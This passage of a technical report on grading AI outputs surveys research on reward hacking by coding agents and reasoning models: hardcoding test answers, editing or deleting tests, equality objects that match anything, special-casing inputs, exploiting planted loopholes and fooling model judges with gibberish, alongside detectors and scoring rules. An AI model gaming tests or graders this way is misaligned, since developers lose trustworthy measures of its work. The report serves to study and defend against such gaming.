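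How much the missed runs matter depends on what the detector is for. Of the 29 gamed runs it missed, 26 had failed visible tests, so an all-or-nothing grader gives them 0 anyway. Khalifa and colleagues leave such runs out of their gaming rate because a program that fails the visible tests has gained nothing. Gabor and colleagues argue that a study of model behaviour should include them because they show what the model tried to do. For a grader, the misses that matter most are the three heuristics that passed every test and got full marks. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so a shortcut that fitted one set could easily fit the other. Held-out inputs from outside the visible range would be more likely to expose it, as 25 exposes the prime heuristic.

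The rate of gaming was much higher on the nine problems with faulty tests than on the 145 sound ones. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the faulty problems and one of the sound ones, Claude Code on three of each, and Gemini CLI on two of the faulty problems and none of the sound ones. One faulty problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the sample input its grader accepted only (20250126, 1), which a program written to solve the problem could not be expected to find. Faulty tests can cause gaming as well as false fails, so if several models game the same task, the developer should check the task's tests before blaming the models.

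### Checking for changed files

A grader can detect changed tests by hashing each test file before and after the run and comparing the hashes. This takes little compute, needs no extra tests and catches every edit to those files. It doesn't catch special-casing, altered comparisons or heuristics, because they leave the test files unchanged.

Countdown-Code is a task designed so that checking the files for changes is enough to catch every gamed run. The model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the test. It returns both files, so it can alter either. A separate program, which the model can't influence, checks the expression against the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count a run as gamed if the test passes but the expression is wrong, which can only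 happen if the model changed something other than the blank.

The researchers used this task to study how gaming starts. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write example solutions and kept the roughly 15,600 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which gamed it. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. The model gamed 96.3% of the problems, nearly always by making the test return True. The same model didn't learn to game from reinforcement learning alone, and gaming stayed near zero when the researchers removed the gamed examples before training. A detector is therefore also useful for cleaning training data.

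A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family did learn to game without any examples. It did so on 60.7% of the problems, always by changing the problem and never the test. In one run, it couldn't reach the target of 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. A file check must therefore cover the problem's inputs as well as its tests.

When the researchers moved the trained models to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the models switched to special-casing. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the visible tests, a model judge classed 38% as gamed, up from 3% before any of this training. A file check that caught all the gaming in the number game would miss special-casing.

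Models also differ in which cheating methods they use most. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort successful cheating attempts by method. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of these attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods (changing tests, altering comparisons, keeping extra state and special-casing) in more than 14% of theirs. A check for changed test files would therefore catch most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss much of it by GPT-5 and o3, so comparing their flagged rates would be unfair.

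False alarms are also possible, because a model may change test files even when its program is correct. In EvilGenie, Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted test files in five of its 145 runs on sound problems (one passage of the paper says six). Each time, it had already passed the tests with a correct program, and Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up its own test files. In another run, it edited the test script because it suspected a fault in how the script handled input, and it also removed the time limit. Gabor and colleagues classed this edit as reward hacking, although the program was also correct under the original script.

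A grader can avoid most of these problems by running the final tests from its own clean copy of the files, stored where the program can't reach them. Editing the tests then doesn't help, and a program that tries to read the visible test file won't find it. If the grader also converts the returned value to plain text before comparing it, an object written to equal everything no longer passes. The file check still records what the model did, but the score no longer depends on that check.

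### Checking the source code

A static check inspects the source code without running it. It needs only the program and the visible tests. A simple one looks for numbers from the test inputs:

```python
import ast

def looks_special_cased(source, test_inputs):
    constants = {node.value for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
                 if isinstance(node, ast.Constant)}
    return len(constants & set(test_inputs)) >= 3
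```

The function collects every constant in the program and flags the program if at least three of them are test inputs. It flags the list of tested primes, which contains 2, 7 and 13. The working prime function from the start of the report contains only 1 and 2 from the tests, so it passes. But it also flags an honest function of the kind mentioned earlier, with a table of small primes:

```python
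SMALL_PRIMES = {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29}

def is_prime(n):
    if n < 31:
        return n in SMALL_PRIMES
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

This program is correct for every n, but it contains four of the six test inputs (1, 2, 7 and 13). Requiring five matches would avoid flagging it, but would also avoid flagging the list of tested primes, so no threshold separates the two.

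A similar program appeared in EvilGenie. The tests for one problem required a particular number of decimal places for each answer, with no consistent rule. Claude's program computed the answer correctly, then compared it with values such as 33.4 and 929.0 to print it in the required format. The code contained many values from the tests, but Gabor and colleagues judged it legitimate because it used them only to format answers it had computed. GPT-5, acting as a model judge, had flagged the program, and a check for literal values would probably flag it too.

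The check also misses many programs that game the tests. It misses the heuristic that tests divisibility by 2 and 3, because the only test values in that program are 1 and 2, and it misses the C compiler with the lookup table, because the table stores hashes instead of the inputs. One model that Khalifa and colleagues trained had to write a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The visible tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model's program consisted of `return 1`. No check for test inputs can flag that program, although the model wrote in a comment that the line was there to make the test pass.

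Other static rules can flag code that opens the test file, ends the program early or defines an equality method that always returns True. These patterns have few legitimate uses, so these rules should raise fewer false alarms than a search for literal values. A match on literals is better treated as a reason to investigate. If a flagged program also fails held-out tests, special-casing is much more likely, whereas the legitimate prime table would pass them. The program that adjusts decimal places would need a human reviewer, because the same formatting problem may make it fail held-out tests.

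### Tests that no honest program can pass

Ordinary tasks require someone to judge whether each suspicious program games the tests. ImpossibleBench removes that step by making the tests contradict the task description. In the prime task, for example, a test could expect True for 9. A correct function would then fail, and a program could pass only by violating the description. Every pass therefore counts as gaming, and the ideal score is 0%.

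Zhong and colleagues created two kinds of contradiction. A one-off change replaces a single expected value with a wrong one. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a second that demands a different answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can satisfy both. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of altered tests for 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests, and discarded the 8.8% of one-off and 3.4% of conflicting versions that either one passed. Agents could see and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, but the researchers told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

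The models, all from 2025 or earlier, often cheated anyway. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting ones for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. They cheated much less often on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the models' rates on the contest problems. On conflicting versions, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop at a faulty test and not to tailor its code to the tests. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Even the loosest instructions forbade changing the tests. The effect was smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

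Restricting access to the tests also helped. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating. It didn't stop agents from special-casing tests or altering comparisons.

Giving agents an option to stop also reduced cheating by OpenAI's models on the SWE-bench tasks. The researchers told agents to submit a fixed phrase asking for human help if they found an error in the task, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though both did slightly worse on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less. Allowing several submissions, by contrast, raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%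 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. It also raised the average pass rate on the original ones from 80% to 83%.

Gabor and colleagues question whether every pass should count as gaming. In many of the recorded cheats, the agent corrected a wrong test, which broke an instruction but might have been what a developer wanted. In one case, a faulty test required two references to the same Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition and explained in a comment why the original made no sense. This is less worrying than GPT-5's object that equals any string, but both count equally towards the rate.

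Contradictory tests also can't show whether a particular solution to an ordinary task is gamed. They measure how often a model games the tests when it has no honest way to pass, which may differ from its behaviour elsewhere. On the nine faulty problems in EvilGenie, GPT-5 hardcoded answers 44% of the time, compared with about 0% on the impossible contest problems in a similar set-up. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hardcode an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong, though nine problems are too few to settle this. Solutions that pass contradictory tests are still useful as known cheats for testing other detectors, including model judges.

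### Why the benchmarks disagree about capable models

Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheat more, while Zhao and colleagues find smaller gaps in stronger models. Part of the explanation is that most of the gap in SpecBench comes from incomplete systems, and better models build more complete ones. But even if both benchmarks measured only deliberate gaming, they could still rank the models differently. Suppose a model games only after an honest attempt has failed. Then

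$$P(\text{gamed pass}) = P(\text{honest attempt fails}) \times P(\text{tries to game}) \times P(\text{gaming works}).$$

An example with invented numbers shows how a model that games fewer ordinary tasks can game more impossible ones. A weak model fails honestly on 60% of ordinary tasks, tries to game the tests in 20% of those cases, and succeeds in half of those attempts, so it games 6% of tasks. A strong model fails honestly on 10%, tries to game the tests in 40% of those cases, and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so it games 3.6%. On impossible tasks, honest attempts always fail, so the rates rise to 10% for the weak model and 36% for the strong one.

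In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible version of a task if the original version was easy, which fits this account. No impossible version can be passed honestly, so an easier code base mainly makes it easier to find a way around the tests. Zhong and colleagues likewise suggest that on harder tasks, agents may need more time to understand the code before they can cheat.

But factors other than capability also affect how often models cheat. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues tested several generations of Anthropic's reasoning models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, and found that gaming declined as the models solved more problems. They caution that the newer models may have gamed less only because they found the fixed set of problems easier, and may still game harder ones.

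### Changing inputs in ways that should not matter

A grader can also run the same output on a transformed version of the task. Helff and colleagues call this method isomorphic perturbation testing, and their renaming check for train puzzles is an example. The method flags an output that passes on the original task but fails on the renamed one. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming because the colours stay the same. The method needs neither a second answer from the model nor access to its reasoning.

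On 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, the method flagged 4 answers from GPT-5, 83 from GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting and 368 from GPT-5 nano. It flagged none from GPT-5 mini at the low setting. It also found no shortcuts in models such as GPT-4o that, as far as Helff and colleagues could tell, had not been trained with RLVR. Two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR had none, so this training doesn't always lead to shortcuts.

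These shortcuts would have reversed the ranking of some models. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano solved 3% after renaming, but another 184 of its answers passed only the original check. A grader without the renaming step would have given it about 77% and GPT-5 about 50%, even though GPT-5 really did solve half of the puzzles.

The experiments cover only logic puzzles, but the idea also applies to many programming tasks. If a function should return the largest number in a list, shuffling the list must not change the answer, and adding 10 to every number must raise it by 10. A grader can apply such changes to the visible tests and work out the new expected answers from the old ones. Renaming a variable in a test program would have exposed the C compiler with the lookup table, because the new name changes the program's hash but not its output, and the new hash would not have been in the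 table. The method won't catch a heuristic that treats the original and changed inputs alike, and some tasks offer few suitable changes. For `is_prime`, the answer for one n usually doesn't determine the answer for another, so the grader needs ordinary held-out tests.

### Planted loopholes

A developer can plant a known loophole and record whether the model uses it, instead of searching finished programs for every possible trick. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with text games such as Wordle and Battleship. They added a simulated file system to each game and placed one or more loopholes in it. In single-player games, the model could find a bug in the game's source code or a file containing the solution. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. A program logs every action and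 flags the ones that use a loophole, without a human reviewer or model judge.

The researchers tested 12 models, including several from 2026, on 21 games. Each model played sequences of three games with memory of the earlier ones, and a sequence counted as hacked if the model used a loophole at least once. The average rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate also varied greatly with the type of loophole. On average, models exploited the bug in 34.8% of sequences but changed what the opponent sees in 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of sequences, so a model's behavior with one planted loophole is weak evidence of how it will treat others.

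In separate experiments with five models, Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the games and the instructions. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, as the formula above predicts when honest attempts fail more often. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini even hacked less. In ten-game sequences of Wordle, models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but after using it once, they nearly always used it again. A short test can therefore underestimate how often a model would hack in longer use.

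The automatic verdict depends on how the developer defines a hack. Opening the solution file counts as one even if the model was only looking through the folder and ignored the answer. The log also covers only the planted loopholes, so it misses any others a model finds.

A model that doesn't exploit a loophole may still be able to. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% and Qwen less than 5%.

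## Scoring short answers against a reference

Many tasks ask for a number, a name or a formula rather than a program. The grader finds the final answer in the reply, converts it to a standard form (normalisation) and compares it with a stored reference answer. These steps can reject correct answers if they are too strict, or let a model score without answering the question if they are too loose.

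### Extracting, normalising and comparing

A reply to a mathematics question may contain dozens of numbers before the answer, so developers usually tell the model to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command. The grader then reads only what is in the box. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, reports that changing only how the answer is extracted can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Published scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same extraction method.

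Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, a final full stop or the dollar signs around a formula. Other symbols, such as the percent sign, change the value, so a grader that deletes the sign from "37.5%" must also divide by 100 to get 0.375.

Suppose the question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in three tosses of a fair coin, and the reference is 3/8. In the table below, the alias list contains "3/8" and "0.375", the numeric rule accepts any value within 0.001 of the reference, and the symbolic rule requires exact mathematical equality.

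| Reply | Exact string | Alias list | Numeric tolerance | Symbolic equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.375 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 6/16 | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.3755 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Exact matching works for fixed categories. Alias lists suit names with several spellings, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", but someone has to think of every spelling in advance. A numeric tolerance works for measurements and questions that ask for a rounded value, but it can go wrong with large whole numbers. *Checking the Checkers* describes a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01% of the reference would have this effect, because 0.01% of 10,000 is 1. Graders should compare whole numbers exactly.

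Symbolic comparison also handles formulas. To compare (x − 1)(x + 1) with x² − 1, the grader subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to 0. Simplification sometimes fails on expressions that are equal, so the grader can also substitute several random values for x and compare the results. For multiple-choice questions, the grader compares only the letter of the chosen option.

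This short grader handles fractions and decimals:

```python
import re
from fractions import Fraction

def grade(reply, reference):
    boxes = set(re.findall(r"\\boxed\{([^{}]*)\}", reply))
    if len(boxes) != 1:
        return False
    answer = boxes.pop().replace(" ", "").rstrip(".")
    try:
        return Fraction(answer) == Fraction(reference)
    except (ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
        return answer == reference
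```

If the replies in the table are in boxes, the grader accepts the three correct ones and rejects 0.3755. But it also rejects `\boxed{\frac{3}{8}}`, the usual way to write the fraction in LaTeX, because its search pattern doesn't allow braces inside the box. Improving the comparison wouldn't fix this, so the grader should record whether each rejection came from extraction or comparison. A reply without a box may also be an abstention, which the grader should record separately.

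### How often rule-based graders are wrong

The 14% of correct answers that rule-based graders rejected, mentioned at the start of the report, comes from a test by Huang and colleagues. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four sets of mathematics problems used for training and collected 8,000 answers from models of different strengths. GPT-4o labelled each answer as equivalent to the reference or not. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based graders on the answers of one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on a set of general science questions. The table gives the share of correct answers that each grader rejected:

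| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly text matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The 14% is the average for the text-matching grader on the four mathematics sets. The other two graders, which can interpret LaTeX formulas, average 7 to 8%. False passes were rare, since at least 98% of the answers each grader accepted were correct.

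Math-Verify rejected an average of 8% of the correct answers from the two DeepSeek reasoning models and a clearly smaller share from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the hardest questions, whose answers tend to be complicated expressions. These uneven rejection rates can hide much of the difference between two models. In a hypothetical example, a model that is right on 70% of questions but has 3% of its correct answers rejected scores 68%, while a model that is right on 80% but has 12% of its correct answers rejected scores 70%.

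Error rates are much higher on questions chosen because their answers are hard to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested three rule-based graders on 750 answers to 250 such problems. The graders accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers. The last two both use the Math-Verify library, so the 30-point difference between them comes from how each one calls it. A model judge trained to check answers accepted 49.5% of the correct ones, and about one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong. The best rule-based grader did better on both measures, so it makes sense to configure the rules properly before adding a model.

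A low figure can also mean that the grader was used on answers it wasn't designed to handle. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) therefore lists the formats each grader is said to support and counts errors only on those. For example, if a component only normalises answers, rejecting one that is still wrapped in `\boxed{}` doesn't count as an error.

### Why correct answers fail

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the causes. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, then examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models reviewed the rejected answers, and both judged 38.5% of them correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one.

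This 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while Huang and colleagues' figures are shares of the correct ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the grader rejects 10% of the correct answers. If the grader also rejects all 200 wrong answers, 80 of its 280 rejections are errors, or 29%. If the model answers 900 correctly, the share rises to 47%, although the grader is no worse.

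Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven groups:

| Cause | Reference | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

Differences in wording were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. Some of the examples are debatable. For example, 85.71 is a rounded value of 600/7, so rejecting it is an error only if the question allows rounding. The rate of 38.5% depends partly on such choices.

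Rules can fix several of these causes with little computation. A grader can ignore the order of a set, convert intervals to inequalities, or compare fractions with decimals. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a text match rejected 0.028672 because the reference was 448/15625, although the two are exactly equal. It is harder to write rules for differences in wording, or for answers that are equivalent only in context, such as 45° and π/4 in a question about an angle, which Huang and colleagues found among the false fails.

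Sometimes the reference is wrong or incomplete. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that took answers a grader had rejected and used them as labels that were meant to be wrong. Of these labels, 16.4% were correct, either because the reference was incomplete or because the comparison had failed.

False fails do the most harm in training when they affect a whole group of replies, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reply gets 0. Early in one of the training runs by Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier rejected every reply to 50% of the questions, while the reviewing models rejected every reply to only 35%. Correct replies to the same question tend to use the same notation and be wrongly rejected together. If errors were independent, a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers would almost never reject eight correct replies to the same question. *Checking the Checkers* reports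 a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

### Giving rejected answers a second check

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so only the answers they reject need a second check. A two-stage grader applies a strict rule first and sends the rejected answers to a model judge. This saves compute and limits the errors a poor judge can introduce. On 500 MATH problems, Cai and colleagues counted 52 false fails and no false passes for a rule-based grader, compared with 81 false fails and 168 false passes for a model judge.

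Huang and colleagues paired Math-Verify with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to make a two-stage grader. On the fixed set of answers, the share of correct answers that the grader accepted rose by about 3 percentage points, and about 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the DeepScaleR problems. Its best average on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3% with the two-stage grader and 55.0% with the rule alone, but training with the two-stage grader took 25.7% longer.

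To improve the judge, the researchers trained it on about 20,000 labelled examples. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But when the researchers used the judge to train a model, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to submit a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The model's best average was 55.6%, barely above the result with the rule alone, and its performance later collapsed.

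Huang and colleagues therefore recommend judges that give a verdict without writing any reasoning, because a misleading answer can't influence reasoning that the judge never writes. In a training run with one such judge, xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. However, another trained judge that writes out its reasoning also caused no visible exploitation on DeepScaleR, so the format of the verdict is only part of the explanation. A simple rule applied before the judge, rejecting any answer that contains no letter or digit or is far longer than the reference, would have stopped both exploits too.

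Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that answers only "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them false fails, and using it adds about 6% to the compute needed for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with TinyV averaged 54.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.8% with Prime Verifier alone. Nearly all of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, the set of 250 hard-to-check problems that Tao and colleagues later used, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The other three scores changed by about one point or less. The experiment favoured TinyV because the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions chosen for their false fails.

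Cai and colleagues had less success with the same judge. They trained four models with the rule alone, with a model judge alone, with the rule plus TinyV, and with a further correction described below. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Rule only | Judge only | Rule, then TinyV | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
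| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The second check helped only the DeepSeek model, and by less than the margin of error. But TinyV reviewed only about a tenth of the rejected answers, chosen at random, so most false fails remained. Two replies with the same correct answer could also get different rewards, depending on which one TinyV reviewed. Huang et al. and Xu et al. rechecked every rejected answer and saw improvements. The studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that a developer who adds a judge should have it review all rejections.

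The correction uses TinyV's verdicts to estimate ρ, the share of correct answers that the rule rejects. Each accepted reply then gets the weight ρ and each rejected reply gets ρ − 1. The average weight of a correct reply is

$$(1-\rho)\,\rho + \rho\,(\rho-1) = 0,$$

so false fails no longer push the model away from correct answers on average, while wrong answers still get a negative weight. This version beat the rule alone for all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. It is unclear whether the estimate of ρ deserves the credit. The weight is simply the usual reward of 1 or 0 minus the constant 1 − ρ, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update in the simplest form of the algorithm. To keep the correction from cancelling out, they also stopped adjusting rewards by each group's mean and standard deviation, and this change may account for some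 or all of the gain.

Tao and colleagues keep the rule's verdict and use a reward model to rank the replies within the accepted and the rejected group. A correct answer that the rule rejected can then still rank above the wrong ones, and the model being trained can learn from a set of replies that all failed the rule. On hard-to-check test problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% with the rule alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone.

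The benefit of any of these additions depends on the training questions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule with two model judges on two training sets, and a strong judge mattered most on the set whose answers were harder to verify. If most answers are plain numbers, a well-configured rule may be enough.

### Answers written to exploit the rules

Rules also have gaps that a model could learn to use. Most of them let a reply cover several possible answers at once:

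| Loose rule | How a reply can exploit it | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reference appears anywhere in the reply | mention many candidates in the working | read only the marked final answer |
| Any box contains the right answer | put each candidate in its own box | require all boxes to agree |
| The box includes the reference | write "3/8 or 1/2" in one box | compare the whole content of the box |
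| The list includes every reference solution | add every other plausible solution | require the two sets to be identical |
| The answer is symbolically equal to the reference | repeat the question's own expression, such as 17 × 23 | require a single evaluated number |
| The right option letter appears | name all the letters | require exactly one letter |

Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a scoring rule accepted any reply with at least one correct boxed answer, a reply that boxed all 1,000 numbers would be marked correct on every question.

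Yet *MATH-Beyond* (2025) recommends that graders accept a reply if any of its boxes is correct. In its example, the reference is 42 and the reply boxes 42 first and 84 later. This suits the benchmark, which collects problems that open models fail to solve even in 1,024 attempts. Wrongly failing a reply could make a solved problem look unsolved, and the models had no chance to learn from the grader. In training, the same rule would reward listing several answers. The stricter rule rejects some honest replies that box an intermediate result, so the prompt should tell the model to box only its final answer.

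Models don't always find such gaps. When Huang and colleagues trained with the rule-based grader alone, its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Closing the gaps is still worthwhile, since each fix takes only a few lines of code.

### When to use multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions avoid most matching problems because the grader only has to compare letters. The grader should store the correct letter separately from the option's text. Otherwise, it may reject the reply "C" because the reference is "C) 1000", a failure that *MATH-Beyond* lists.

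The main cost is guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

Huang and colleagues tested their science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult questions with four options each. The untrained model scored 36.4%, which by this formula corresponds to answering about 15% of the questions without guessing. The options also make the task easier because a model can rule out implausible ones or substitute each into an equation instead of solving it. Outside tests, people rarely include possible answers with their questions.

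Multiple choice is worth these drawbacks when correct answers vary too much in wording for a rule to match and no trustworthy judge is available. On the general science questions, for example, the three rule-based graders rejected 42 to 65% of the correct free-form answers. Multiple choice is better suited to comparing models than to training them, because in training a random guess gets the reward a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

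In mathematics, a developer can often make the comparison just as simple by rewording the question. Instead of asking for the probability of two heads, the developer can write that the probability is m/n in lowest terms and ask for m + n. The only correct answer is 11, which a grader can match exactly and a model is unlikely to guess.

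## Giving credit for abstaining

A plain pass/fail grader rewards guessing because it gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better however small p is.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how scoring by accuracy alone can distort a comparison. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so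 o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

### The threshold rule

To make abstaining worthwhile, a grader has to charge for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence threshold, the probability of being correct above which answering should score better on average than abstaining. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is correct with probability p then earns, on average,

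$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only when p exceeds t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

The same rule appears in the literature on three scales:

| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |
| Reduced stakes | 1 − t | 0 | −t |
| Abstention reward | 1 | t | 0 |

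Multiplying the first row by 1 − t gives the second, and adding t to the second gives the third. Neither step changes how systems rank at any one threshold. But the scales can rank systems differently when scores are averaged over several thresholds, because the penalty scale magnifies differences at high t.

Some developers choose the points directly. If a correct answer earns a, an abstention earns g and a wrong answer costs b, answering pays when pa − (1 − p)b > g, which means

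$$p > \frac{b+g}{a+b}.$$

With +1 for a correct answer, +0.4 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 1.4/2, or 0.7. This calculation is worth doing before publishing a scheme, because points that look strict can imply a low threshold. For example, +4, 0 and −1 penalises errors but still makes a guess worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 20%.

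Suppose system A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while system B answers 60 and gets 50 right. Their net points on the penalty scale are:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20 | −40 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy puts A first. But compared with B, A's 40 additional answers brought only 10 more correct ones and 30 more errors. That is a success rate of 25%, so A is ahead only when t is below 0.25. B's own answers are right 83% of the time, which is enough at t = 0.75 but not at t = 0.9, where a program that always abstains would win. In general, the net score per question is

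$$\text{coverage} \times \frac{\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t}{1-t},$$

where coverage is the share of questions the system answers. A report of such scores should include the always-abstain line, since many published systems fall below it.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

If the prompt doesn't mention a penalty that the grader applies, the model can't match its caution to the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule next to the question. The idea first appeared in a 2025 preprint. A prompt might state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit, or that only correct answers count and the model should always guess. The same model can then adapt to either kind of test, much as students guess more freely when an exam has no penalty for errors.

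Their case study asked whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it submits the first, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows scores on SimpleQA without and with this consistency check:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Net score at t = 0.5, rule not stated | Net score at t = 0.5, rule stated |
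|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
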